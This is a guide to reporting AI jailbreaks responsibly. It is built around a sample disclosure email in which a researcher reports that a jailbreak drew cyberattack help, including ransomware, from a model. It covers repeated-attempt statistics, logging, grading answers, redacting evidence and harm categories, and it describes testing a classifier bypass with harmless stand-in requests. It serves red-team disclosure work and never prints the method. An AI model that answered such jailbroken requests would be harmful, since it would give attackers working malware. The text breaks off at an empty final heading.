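> Observed behaviour: With the jailbreak, it helped with 8 of the 10.
>
> Reproduction: I made 5 attempts at each kind of task. With the jailbreak, 34 of 50 succeeded. Without it, 1 of 50 did. For the method, see encrypted attachment A.
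>
> Evidence: Attachment A also contains a log of all 100 attempts and the rules I used to score them. It contains no harmful answers, but your staff may be able to find those in your logs from the request identifiers.
>
> Severity:
>
> - Type of harm: cyberattacks on other people's systems
> - Beyond the baseline: 9 of the 34 answers, in 3 kinds of task
> - Breadth: 8 of 10 kinds of task; other models not tested
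> - Ease of attack: needs an ordinary API account; attachment A describes the skill and time required
> - Public knowledge: I have found no public description of the method
>
> Suggested fix: Attachment A suggests one change to your safeguards. I can repeat the tests after you make a change.
>
> Who else knows: I have told nobody else, and I have seen no sign that anyone is using the method.
>
> Publication: I propose a 90-day embargo. The 90th day is a Sunday, so I would publish on Monday 8 March 2027. If that date causes a problem, please suggest another.
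>
> Contact: Ruth Halloran, independent researcher, ruth@halloran.example. My public key is attached. You may credit me by name, but please ask before sharing my contact details.
>
> Regards,
>
> Ruth Halloran

A triager at Northmoor can check the figures against each other before opening the attachment. Five attempts at each of 8 kinds of task allow at most 40 successes, so the reported 34 is possible. The success rate is 68% with the jailbreak and 2% without it, which suggests that the jailbreak causes the increase. The 9 most serious answers come from 3 kinds of task, so the triager should test those first.

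Halloran describes each severity factor but gives no overall rating, because she doesn't know which scale Northmoor uses. If a form requires a single rating, she should name the scale it comes from, since "high" could mean different things to her and to the triager.

The same text works on a web form. The reporter can paste the summary into the description field, put the other parts in any matching fields and add anything left over below the summary. If the form offers no way to ask for an embargo, the publication paragraph should come straight after the summary, where the triager won't miss it.

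### Defects a recipient notices at once

The email should give the exact model name, version, access channel and test dates. "Your chatbot" or "the latest model" doesn't identify what the reporter tested, because the company may run several versions at once and may release a newer one before someone opens the email. If the product doesn't display a version, the reporter should say so and give the time and session identifier of each test, which may let staff look up the version.

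When one email reports a jailbreak, a billing error and a privacy complaint, the triager has to separate them before doing anything else, and the least serious may delay the rest. The reporter should send each one separately, starting with the most dangerous. If an attack depends on two flaws, one report can cover both, but the summary should explain why neither is enough alone.

Screenshots are useful supporting evidence, but a report containing only screenshots is hard to test. Staff have to retype the request from an image, and they can't see what came earlier in the conversation or how many attempts failed before the one shown. The reporter should put the exact requests and the attempt log in the encrypted attachment as text. They can also include a redacted screenshot if it shows something text can't, such as a warning that appeared beside the answer.

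The worst defect is a demand for payment. A sentence such as "I will send the details once we agree a fee" reads as extortion, even if the writer only wants fair pay for weeks of work. Anthropic specifically forbids such demands, and a reporter who makes one loses the protection of the company's safe harbour. The reporter should delete the demand and send the full details. If the company runs a bounty programme that covers the flaw, they can submit the report there, and the programme's rules will determine any reward. Otherwise, once the company has confirmed that it can open the attachment, they can ask whether it offers rewards.

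## Reproduction steps for a model that answers differently each time

In the sample email, Ruth Halloran tells Northmoor that her jailbreak worked in 34 of 50 attempts. If she had written only "it worked for me", a triager who tried it once and got a refusal couldn't have known whether the report was wrong or the jailbreak had just failed that time. With the counts, the triager can work out how many attempts to make and what result to expect.

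### Why one success proves little

People who use a model through an API can often control how random its answers are with a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but Anthropic warns in its API documentation that results aren't fully deterministic even then. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values, describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers became identical only when the lab used software that gives the same result however the server groups incoming requests. Companies that host models don't currently guarantee this.

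A model sometimes refuses a harmful request on one attempt and answers it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Where a model gave a full answer at least once, an attacker would typically need about two tries to get one. Larsen used no jailbreaks, and the models were much smaller than Claude or ChatGPT, so these percentages may not apply to a commercial product. They still show why a single attempt is weak evidence that a model will refuse a request or answer it.

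Answers may differ by chance or because the company has updated the model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, lets users fix the seed, a number that makes the model's random choices repeatable, but warns that updates behind the scenes may still change the answers.

The model's answers can also depend on the account, since a chat app may draw on earlier conversations and a company may trust some accounts more than others. OpenAI's safety bounty covers manipulation of "account trust signals", but that doesn't show that the signals affect refusals.

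Most products also give the model hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, so the same model may refuse a request on one website and answer it through the API. A separate classifier can also block a request the model would have answered, and on Fable 5 the reply may then come from an older model.

### Running the test

The reporter should settle on the exact wording of the jailbreak before counting anything. While developing it, they probably changed the wording after each refusal and stopped when it worked, so those attempts are no guide to how often the final version succeeds. The test itself has seven steps:

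1. Write down the model version, settings, system prompt and tools, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Write down what will count as a success, a partial answer and a failure.
3. Choose the tasks and the number of attempts at each. Halloran chose 10 kinds of cyber task and 5 attempts at each.
4. Start a new session for every attempt, with any memory feature switched off, so that one answer can't influence the next.
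5. Make the same number of control attempts, alternating them with the test attempts so that a silent update affects both.
6. Keep every result. Don't stop early after a run of successes or replace a refusal with another try.
7. Repeat the test on another day or from another account.

Each day for five days, Halloran tried every task once with the jailbreak and once without it. If the jailbreak had stopped working on the Wednesday, she could have told Northmoor when to look for a change.

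A second account should belong to the reporter or to a colleague who has agreed to help, and the company's terms must allow it. Nobody should open one to get around a suspension, because that would weaken any claim to be acting in good faith.

Setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results can change the rate the reporter is trying to measure. In one worked example that *GYROval* cites, moving from a temperature of 1 to 0 raised the expected score from two-thirds to three-quarters. It is better to test with the default settings, as Halloran did, because most users have them. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, users can't turn off thinking on Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, but they can change the effort level, so the log should include it.

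Five attempts per task is a compromise, because more attempts would give a more precise rate but could also increase the number of dangerous answers. Under its programme for security researchers, Anthropic tells them not to exploit a vulnerability beyond the minimum they reasonably need to prove it. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, but the rule is sensible for them too.

### What to log

The log should let the company's staff find each attempt in their own records and repeat it. It needs one row per attempt, with these details:

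| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Number, task, and whether it was a test or a control |
| Time | Date and time in UTC |
| Identifier | Code for the request or conversation |
| Account | Account or organisation ID, but never a password or API key |
| Model | Version requested and, if visible, the version that answered |
| Access | Website, app, API or another company's product, and the country |
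| Settings | Temperature, effort level, system prompt and tools |
| Input | Exact text sent, including earlier messages and files |
| Result | Success, partial answer, refusal, classifier block or technical error |
| Grader | Who or what judged the answer |

Every response from Claude's API includes a request ID, which Anthropic asks users to give when they contact support about a particular request. People who use Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, receive two IDs and should send Anthropic the one labelled "request-id". For a chat app, the reporter can copy the conversation's web address. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they would like reporting forms to offer more than a text box for this, such as an automatically generated link.

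The reporter should not count a technical error, such as an overloaded server, as a refusal, but should log it and try again. Anthropic's software libraries automatically retry some failed requests, twice by default, so a single attempt may leave several entries in the company's records.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving raw outputs, partly because commercial services change without notice. This is good advice for refusals and harmless answers, but for harmful answers the log can give the identifier instead of the text. If the company has agreed not to retain data from the reporter's organisation, the reporter should mention this, because staff may not be able to use the identifier to find the conversation.

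### Calculating the success rate

Halloran's success rate was 68%, but another 50 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the rate is. If many people repeated the test and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small tests with yes-or-no results:

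$$\frac{s+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of successes, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $s=34$ and $n=50$, the interval is 0.667 ± 0.125, or about 54% to 79%. The control had 1 success in 50, or 2%, and its interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. The two intervals are so far apart that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

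The textbook formula works badly here. It gives the control an interval from -2% to 6%, although a rate can't be negative. For zero successes in 50, it gives an interval of exactly zero, as if the test had proved that the flaw could never appear. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that even with 100 results, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results.

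SciPy, a free Python library, calculates the interval with `binomtest(34, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut for working by hand, which is to add two successes and two failures to the counts before using the textbook formula. Halloran's 34 of 50 becomes 36 of 54, and the interval is again about 54% to 79%. The shortcut works less well for her control, where the lower end still falls below zero.

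### Why the total needs a table by task

All these calculations treat the 50 attempts as independent, but five attempts at one task share the same request. If the model refuses it once, it will probably refuse it again. The second refusal therefore provides less new information than a refusal of a different task would. Halloran's attachment should include a table like this one, with the number of successes in five attempts at each task:

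| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With jailbreak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer with little time should start with tasks 1 to 4, where the jailbreak worked every time. If Northmoor had only the total, its staff might try task 9, get five refusals and close the report.

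The results for individual tasks are still imprecise. With five attempts, the Wilson interval for five successes runs from 57% to 100%, and the interval for zero successes runs from 0% to 43%. Halloran should therefore write "no successes in 5 attempts" for tasks 9 and 10, not "the jailbreak doesn't work".

The overall interval of 54% to 79% is reasonable for these ten tasks but too narrow as an estimate for cyber tasks in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes a correction for grouped results, which widens the interval to about 45% to 91%. Even that may be too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found the correction unreliable in small tests. Allowing for grouping can widen intervals even more when a test repeats the same prompts many times. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that did so were typically about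 four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

This matters when a company sets a minimum success rate, such as OpenAI's 50% for attacks that hijack an agent. Someone with results like Halloran's could say that the attack passed 50% on the ten tasks they tested, but not that it would on others.

### Judging the answers

Someone has to decide which answers count as successes. Under the rule Halloran wrote before her first attempt, an answer succeeds if it gives specific, usable help with the task. Refusals and general warnings fail. She labels partial answers separately and doesn't count them towards the 34.

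Reporters need a rule for partial answers because such answers can be common. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, chosen to include many hard cases. After they settled their disagreements, 108 were still neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. If a reporter counted such answers as successes, a model that mostly hedged could look as dangerous as one that fully complied.

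One person can read all 100 of Halloran's answers. It helps if a second person grades some of them without knowing which came from the control, provided they can do so safely and lawfully.

Larger tests often use another model as the grader, which can introduce serious errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that their accuracy was close to chance. On answers to plain harmful requests, one grader's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58% depending on the model being tested, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was unusually hard because it used only answers that a different automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. All the answers came from open models.

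A grader did much better in *SARSteer* (2025), matching human judgments on 90.8% of 500 answers. But of the 226 answers it marked unsafe, people judged 43 to be safe. If the same share of Halloran's 34 successes were false positives, only about 27 or 28 would be real.

Graders can also contradict themselves. Larsen found 154 requests for which one of the models had given the same answer, word for word, five times, and the grader gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. Using several graders and trusting them when they agree doesn't solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

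An automatic grader is useful for sorting answers, but a person should check every success and a sample of the failures. The reporter should name the grader and its version in the attachment and state how many of its verdicts the person changed. Using a hosted model as the grader also puts the reporter's account at risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions.

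### A flaw that appears once in a thousand attempts

A reporter who gets one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts has found a flaw, but its rate is very uncertain. The Wilson interval runs from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 180. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a triager who makes 50 attempts has only a 5% chance of seeing the flaw and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The reporter should include these numbers in the email so that nobody closes the case after a handful of refusals. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise found that its estimates of failure rates started near zero with few repeats and settled only after a moderate number.

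A flaw that rarely appears can still be dangerous. An attacker can automatically repeat the same request and discard the refusals, which are easy to recognise. A popular product may also receive similar requests thousands of times a day from people who mean no harm.

Someone who came across the answer in ordinary use may not know how rare it is, so they should write "seen once, rate unknown" and send the identifier. If they test further, they should leave the original answer out of the count because it prompted the test. They shouldn't send thousands of dangerous requests to calculate a rate. In its security rules, Anthropic warns against tools that generate a lot of traffic, and it can run a test of that size more safely on its own systems. Its staff may also be able to search their records for similar answers.

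### When the company can't reproduce the flaw

If the company says it couldn't reproduce the flaw, the reporter should ask which model version and settings its staff used, which tasks they tried, how many attempts they made, and whether they found the original requests in their records.

Too few attempts may explain a failure to reproduce the flaw. If a flaw appears in 68% of attempts at a task, five refusals in a row should happen only about once in 300 tests, so the two tests probably differ in some way. If it appears in 10% of attempts, five refusals in a row should happen 59% of the time, so they are little evidence of a difference.

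Staff may also have unknowingly tested a different system, such as an internal test tool that leaves out the app's system prompt or its classifiers. The reporter can offer to repeat a few attempts at an agreed time while staff watch the requests arrive.

If staff find the original harmful answers in their records but get refusals now, the flaw was real and something has changed. The reporter should run a short retest with a control. Halloran could make five new attempts at each of tasks 1 to 4, where she originally succeeded 20 times out of 20. If all 20 failed, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the new success rate on those tasks would be about 16%. She should send Northmoor the result and date, and ask whether it made the change deliberately, because if an unrelated update stopped the jailbreak, another could let it work again. The older version may also still be available through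 the API or in another company's product.

A reporter who rewords the jailbreak until it works again shouldn't present the new result as confirmation of the old one. The reworded version needs its own test and its own count. If neither side can reproduce the flaw and the company has no record of the original answers, the reporter should tell the company so and describe the finding as unconfirmed in anything they publish.

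## Showing harm without sending the harmful text

Ruth Halloran's jailbreak drew 34 harmful answers from Model X, and she sent none of them to Northmoor. Many reporters would have pasted in a whole conversation, including the method, the request and the answer. The company needs the exact method, but it can often work with just the category of the request. It rarely needs the harmful answer word for word, since staff can use the method to produce one and may already have the original in their records.

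### The method

The reporter should send the complete method, because one missing step can make the report unusable. Anthropic pays nothing under its security bounty for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem.

The method belongs in the encrypted attachment. The reporter should download the company's key from its own website and encrypt the file with a free program such as GnuPG. A reporter who wants to read the file again should encrypt it to their own key too. The file's name stays visible, so it should be uninformative, such as "attachment-a".

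If there is no encryption key, the company's reporting form is usually the next best choice because it keeps the method out of ordinary inboxes. However, Anthropic's form runs on HackerOne, a separate company, so some HackerOne staff may also see the report.

Encryption stops protecting the method once someone at the company opens the file and copies it into a ticket. The reporter can limit the damage by writing the method with a blank where the harmful request goes. Staff can fill in their own request, and the reporter can put the exact requests in a second encrypted file that fewer people need to open. The reporter also shouldn't paste the method into another company's chatbot for help with the wording, since that gives the other company a copy.

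### The request

It is enough for the email to give the category of the request, ideally using the company's own name for it. Anthropic publishes a list of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, such as malware development, defence evasion (hiding an attack from security software) and the exfiltration of stolen data. Using one of these names shows the triager which rule the model broke.

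The reporter can also check the list to see whether they have found a flaw at all. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to allow many low-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt.

For chemical or biological weapons, the category can be even broader. A triager can judge how urgent the report is from "instructions for making a chemical weapon". Naming the chemical adds little to that judgment and reveals to everyone who sees the email which weapon the model will discuss.

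The company needs the exact wording of a request that contains expert knowledge, because staff have to judge how much the model added. For example, a trained chemist may get a better answer than a beginner because the chemist's question already includes half the procedure. The request should go in the encrypted file or, if it is too dangerous to copy, stay in the company's records for staff to look up.

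### The harmful answer

The best evidence of a harmful answer is the company's own log of it, which staff can find from the session identifier. A log entry is much harder to fake than a screenshot. The reporter should also give staff permission to open the conversation.

But the logs may not last. OpenAI keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default, but doesn't log them for business customers approved for zero data retention. For some other customers, it keeps encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

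Halloran ran her first test on 23 November and wrote to Northmoor on 7 December. If Northmoor deleted its logs after 30 days, it would start losing her evidence on 23 December, 16 days after her email and long before the embargo ended. The first email should therefore ask the company to preserve the records.

Some records last longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer plans, the company keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as policy violations. A reporter can't count on this, since a jailbreak may have worked because those systems didn't flag it. Anthropic also keeps data associated with user feedback for five years, so pressing the thumbs-down button on the answer may help preserve it.

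The reporter should describe the answer as well, so that the triager can judge its urgency before anyone searches the logs. "Extremely dangerous" is too vague to help. Anthropic grades entries to its biology bounty by how detailed and accurate the answers are, and its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also considers whether an answer would help an expert or only a novice. A description can cover these points without quoting anything:

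| Aspect | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Type | "a program meant to lock a victim's files" |
| Completeness | "an outline", "most of the steps" or "a complete program" |
| Level | "a beginner could follow it" or "it would save a specialist time" |
| Accuracy | "I haven't checked it" or "a specialist found no serious errors" |
| Consistency | "4 of the 5 answers were this complete" |

The description shouldn't identify a missing or incorrect step, because that could help someone repair the instructions. If one answer is much worse than the rest, the reporter should describe it separately. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a single severe answer can raise the rating even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

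A redacted screenshot can show that the model complied without showing what it wrote. The reporter should cover all quantities, names, code and steps, including headings that reveal the order of a procedure. Solid blocks are safer than blurring, which software can sometimes reverse. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath, so the reporter should export the result as a new image. Cropping can also fail, as it did in 2023, when security researchers recovered cropped-out parts of screenshots edited on Google's Pixel phones.

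A file hash lets the reporter prove later what text they had. The SHA-256 algorithm turns any file into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to a long text. Halloran could run `sha256sum answer-23.txt` on Linux, or `Get-FileHash answer-23.txt` in Windows PowerShell, and put the code in her email. If Northmoor later disputed what the answer contained, she could produce the file, and anyone could recalculate the code and check that it matches the one in her email.

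The hash wouldn't prove that Model X wrote the text, and it would be useless once she deleted the file. Hashing is worth the trouble for a serious answer that the company may dispute, but it doesn't justify keeping all 34 answers.

The reporter can sometimes avoid producing a dangerous answer by using a stand-in task, a harmless request that the same safeguard blocks. Antivirus products similarly treat a harmless file, the EICAR test file, as a virus, so customers can check that a scanner works without handling a real virus.

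A reporter may be able to demonstrate a Fable 5 jailbreak with a harmless request, because Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block some harmless cyber requests as a safety margin. If Fable 5 normally blocks the request but answers it when the jailbreak is used, the reporter has shown that the method gets past the classifier. The triager can run the same test without producing anything dangerous.

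A harmless stand-in can make a jailbreak look more powerful than it is. A harmless request at the edge of what the classifier blocks may get through more easily than a plainly dangerous one. The model's training may also make it refuse a dangerous request that the classifier lets through. The reporter should include one or two real examples with the stand-in, or ask the company to suggest a harmless request that its safeguard should always block.

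### A careless evidence paragraph and a safer one

Suppose Halloran wanted to draw Northmoor's attention to one answer. A careless reporter might write:

> Evidence: Your model will write ransomware for anyone! I've pasted my full prompt and the whole answer below and attached the program it wrote. Everything is also in a shared folder in case the attachment doesn't get through. This is seriously dangerous, so please forward it to anyone who needs to see it.

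Halloran could write this instead:

> In attempt 23, on 24 November, Model X wrote a complete program meant to lock a victim's files for ransom, with instructions a beginner could follow. Your policy prohibits this. I have not run the program, so I don't know whether it works. All 5 attempts at this task succeeded with the jailbreak, and none of 5 succeeded without it. Attachment A gives the request identifier, and your staff have my permission to read the conversation. Please preserve it now in case your logs expire after 30 days. Attachment A also contains a harmless request that your safeguard normally blocks, so you can test the method without producing malware. If you need the full answer, I can send it through a secure channel.

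A triager can tell from Halloran's version which rule the model broke, how complete the answer was and whether the model answered because of the jailbreak. She can then call in the right team before opening any file. The careless version gives her only the type of harm and the reporter's alarm. Northmoor's mail filter may also block the attached program, so the report may never arrive. If it does, everyone who receives the forwarded email gets both the jailbreak and the malware.

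### When the company says it can't verify a redacted report

A triager may object that a redacted report asks her to trust a stranger. This is usually a weak objection, because she has the full method and can run it herself. It is stronger if the flaw rarely appears or the logs have expired. The company may also accept that the answer is real but disagree about how dangerous it is. In these cases, the reporter can release more in stages:

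1. In the first email, the reporter describes the answer and offers the full text on request.
2. If staff can't find or reproduce the answer, they ask for it by attempt number and say who will read it.
3. The reporter sends only that answer, encrypted to that person's key.
4. If the two sides still disagree about the danger, they choose an outside expert, who reads the answer and gives both of them a written opinion.

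The offer has to be unconditional. "Available on request" is fine, but "available once you agree to my publication date" is not.

Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) with information that could help attackers redacted, and kept a fuller version internally. Longpre and colleagues similarly designed FLARE-AI to give developers full technical details and incident databases only public information.

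Anthropic also used an outside expert during the dispute over Fable 5. It gave the White House's report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, and asked her to assess it, according to Willison's blog (2026). Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, which makes her opinion easier to trust. But Anthropic still chose her, so a reporter in a similar dispute should ask for a say in the choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an independent organisation, which would have outside specialists check the most serious answers.

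Redaction doesn't explain xAI's silence after Barton-Cooper's report, since nobody at the company asked to see more. But staff may reasonably treat a report as unconfirmed if they can't reproduce the flaw, have no record of it and can't agree on an expert.

### How much testing is enough

The rule of testing no further than necessary also limits how many dangerous answers a reporter should collect. Halloran's 50 attempts produced 34 harmful answers and gave her a success rate with a margin of error of about 12.5 percentage points either way. At the same rate, 200 attempts would have halved the margin but produced 136 harmful answers, and Northmoor would probably have made the same decision.

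Before each new round of attempts, the reporter should ask whether the result could change what the company does. If the answers concern a weapon that could kill many people, one or two are enough to justify a report, and any further attempts should use a stand-in task. People who test through an API can often cap the length of each answer. A shortened answer shows that the model began to help, but not how complete its help would have been.

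The reporter should decide before testing what would make them stop, such as an answer that appears to contain complete instructions for a weapon. This is an exception to the advice against ending a test early. If they do stop for this reason, they should say so in the report, because a test that ends on a success tends to overstate the success rate.

Proving that a model gave harmful instructions doesn't require carrying them out. Halloran didn't run the ransomware. She would have gone too far if she had asked Model X to correct errors in the code or fill in missing steps, because she had already shown that the safeguard failed and a better program would only have been more dangerous to hold.

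### Storing and deleting the evidence

If the company's records are enough, the reporter doesn't need to keep any harmful answers. Otherwise, they should keep as few as possible, in one encrypted folder on a device that doesn't copy files to the cloud. Many phones are unsuitable because they automatically upload every screenshot to a photo service.

The reporter can delete the harmful answers once the company confirms that it has its own copy. They should also delete any backups and tell the company when they have done so. Deleted files can remain on modern drives, which is another reason to encrypt them from the start so that nobody can read them without the key. The test log is worth keeping until after publication in case of a dispute, provided it contains no harmful answers.

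Reporters should keep the original conversation in the product until the company's staff have read it. A deleted Claude chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, on both consumer and commercial plans.

Other people's private data needs stricter treatment. Anthropic's security rules forbid researchers to download or keep data they come across, and require them to report any they see by accident. If a model reveals a stranger's medical record, the reporter should send the identifier and say what kind of data appeared, but shouldn't save the record, even as evidence.

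### Material that is illegal to hold

Saving some harmful answers may be a crime, even for someone who plans to report them. In the UK, for example, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A researcher may well have such an excuse, but sending an identifier instead of the text is safer than relying on a court to agree.

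Child sexual abuse material requires the most caution. Longpre and colleagues note that image and video generators are especially prone to producing it. Among the reporting systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on handling it, although Google directs researchers to its form for illegal content.

Child-safety experts told Longpre and colleagues that they worried most that people might spread illegal material by reporting it. They recommended two reports. The detailed evidence, including prompts and generated images, would go to an authority such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK, with clear guidance on how to submit it. A second report, without any sensitive material, could go to FLARE-AI.

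Some experts wanted to limit or remove free-text boxes from the second report, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content. Reporters would only identify the model and indicate that there was a risk. The experts also wanted warnings to appear when someone chose a category such as "harms to children", since not everyone would file the problem under "sexualization". Developers also wanted reporters to confirm before submitting that they had attached nothing sensitive.

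Longpre and colleagues adopted the broader warnings, but FLARE-AI doesn't accept even the second kind of report. Thorn is the only child-safety organisation they list as consulted, so the advice may not represent the whole field. The stricter approach is still sensible when a mistake could harm a child and expose the reporter to prosecution.

Anyone who comes across such material should stop immediately. They shouldn't repeat the request, take a screenshot, or download or forward anything. Nobody should try to produce it to test a safeguard. They should note the product, date and time, then contact NCMEC, the IWF or the police and wait for instructions before sending any file. If their device has already saved a copy, they should ask the organization they contacted or a lawyer what to do with it.

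Emailing the material to the developer is no safer. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so emailing it such an image could lead to a report about the sender. It also scans images and files uploaded through its API and keeps suspect images for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

The developer should receive no images, prompts or description of the content. If the authority agrees, the reporter can send a short notice:

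> On [date], I reported a child-safety problem with [product] to [authority], reference [number]. I am not sending any material. Please contact [authority] for details.

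## Harm category and what the flaw adds to existing means

In her email, Ruth Halloran gives the type of harm as "cyberattacks on other people's systems" and says that 9 of the 34 harmful answers go beyond the baseline. Northmoor needs to know the type of harm to decide who should read the report. The comparison with the baseline matters because a model can break a rule without giving an attacker anything new.

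### Who gets hurt, and how

A harm category should identify who could get hurt and how, which "misuse" and "unsafe content" don't do. Ransomware hurts the owners of the locked computers, while a chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating hurts the person using it. The same jailbreak might cause both harms, but the company needs a malware specialist for the first and someone who understands eating disorders for the second.

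Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI's reports so that a company can automatically send each one to its security, privacy, safeguards or user support team, depending on the kinds of impact the reporter selects. Choosing the wrong category could therefore delay the response by days. For example, if Halloran chose "privacy loss" because ransomware gangs often steal files before locking them, Northmoor's privacy team might spend a week looking for a leak in the company's own systems.

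The reporter should also name the part of the usage policy that the answers appear to break. FLARE-AI links to the relevant policies once the reporter selects a product. If the reporter can't find a rule that the answers break, the safeguard may have been blocking a harmless request as a precaution, and they should say only that they got past the safeguard.

### One finding under two lists

FLARE-AI bases its harm categories on a list from AIAAIC, an independent project that keeps a public record of AI incidents. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues to write it. They divide harm into nine types:

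- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These types contain 69 specific harms, and one case can involve several. Each harm is "actual" if public sources report that it has happened, or "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders. It has four classes:

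| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
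| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Halloran's attempt 23, in which Model X wrote a ransomware program, would fit the two lists like this:

| | AIAAIC list | Anthropic's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Main entry | Financial and business: damage to business operations or infrastructure | Prohibited use: destructive impact |
| Other entries | Financial loss; loss of life, if the victim is a hospital | Prohibited use: malware development |
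| Actual or potential | Potential | No such distinction |

The AIAAIC entry depends on the victim, and the Anthropic entry depends on what the user asked the model to do. A reporter who gives both saves the company from translating one into the other.

Two similar findings can share a category on the AIAAIC list but fall into different categories on Anthropic's. Suppose a model writes one email that tricks an accountant into paying a fake invoice and another that tricks her into opening malware. Both could cause financial loss, so they share an entry on the AIAAIC list. Anthropic prohibits the malware email as a cyber use, but its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware. A report about fake invoices therefore probably belongs at Anthropic's general safety address rather than in its cyber jailbreak programme.

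Some labels are easy to misread. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they couldn't tell whether "autonomy" meant an AI system acting on its own, for example by copying itself, or people losing control over their own decisions. In the AIAAIC list, it means the second. The list also hasn't had much outside testing; Abercrombie and colleagues tried it on 39 incidents, but only within their own working group. The reporter should choose the closest entry and add a plain sentence such as "this could lock a company out of its own files".

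### What attackers already have

Anthropic classes finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other tools can already find it, and as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it. A reporter needs to know what those tools and models can do to choose between the two classes.

A flaw's *counterfactual harm* is the harm it makes possible beyond what an attacker could already do with existing sources and tools, which are called the *baseline*. The closest measure on Anthropic's draft CJS scale is capability gain, which runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 4 if its answers could have severe consequences and either match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts' work. If it scores 0, the rating stops there and the finding is CJS-0, or "informational", no matter how many tasks the jailbreak works on.

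The reporter can make the comparison in five steps:

1. **Name the attacker.** A program that saves a beginner a month may save a professional ten minutes. State the attacker's skill, money and access.
2. **Choose the baseline and date it.** Include search engines, textbooks, existing security tools and other AI models. Open-weight models belong here too, because anyone can download and run them.
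3. **Give both sides the same time.** If the attacker has two hours with the jailbreak, allow two hours with the baseline.
4. **Ask a specialist to judge the results blind.** Put the answers and the baseline material in the same format, remove anything that identifies the source, and mix up the order.
5. **Report the difference.** Say how much time the jailbreak saved, what skill it replaced, or how much better the result was.

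A flaw's score can change a great deal depending on whether the attacker is an expert or a beginner. Anthropic gives the most weight to help for experts, because it may make new kinds of attack possible. A guide that helps only beginners would score lower, although far more people could use it. Reporters should describe the gain for both groups if they can.

The specialist should also consider how many answers are wrong. If a model lists 50 vulnerabilities and only 3 are real, an expert still has to find those 3. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

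### Halloran's comparison

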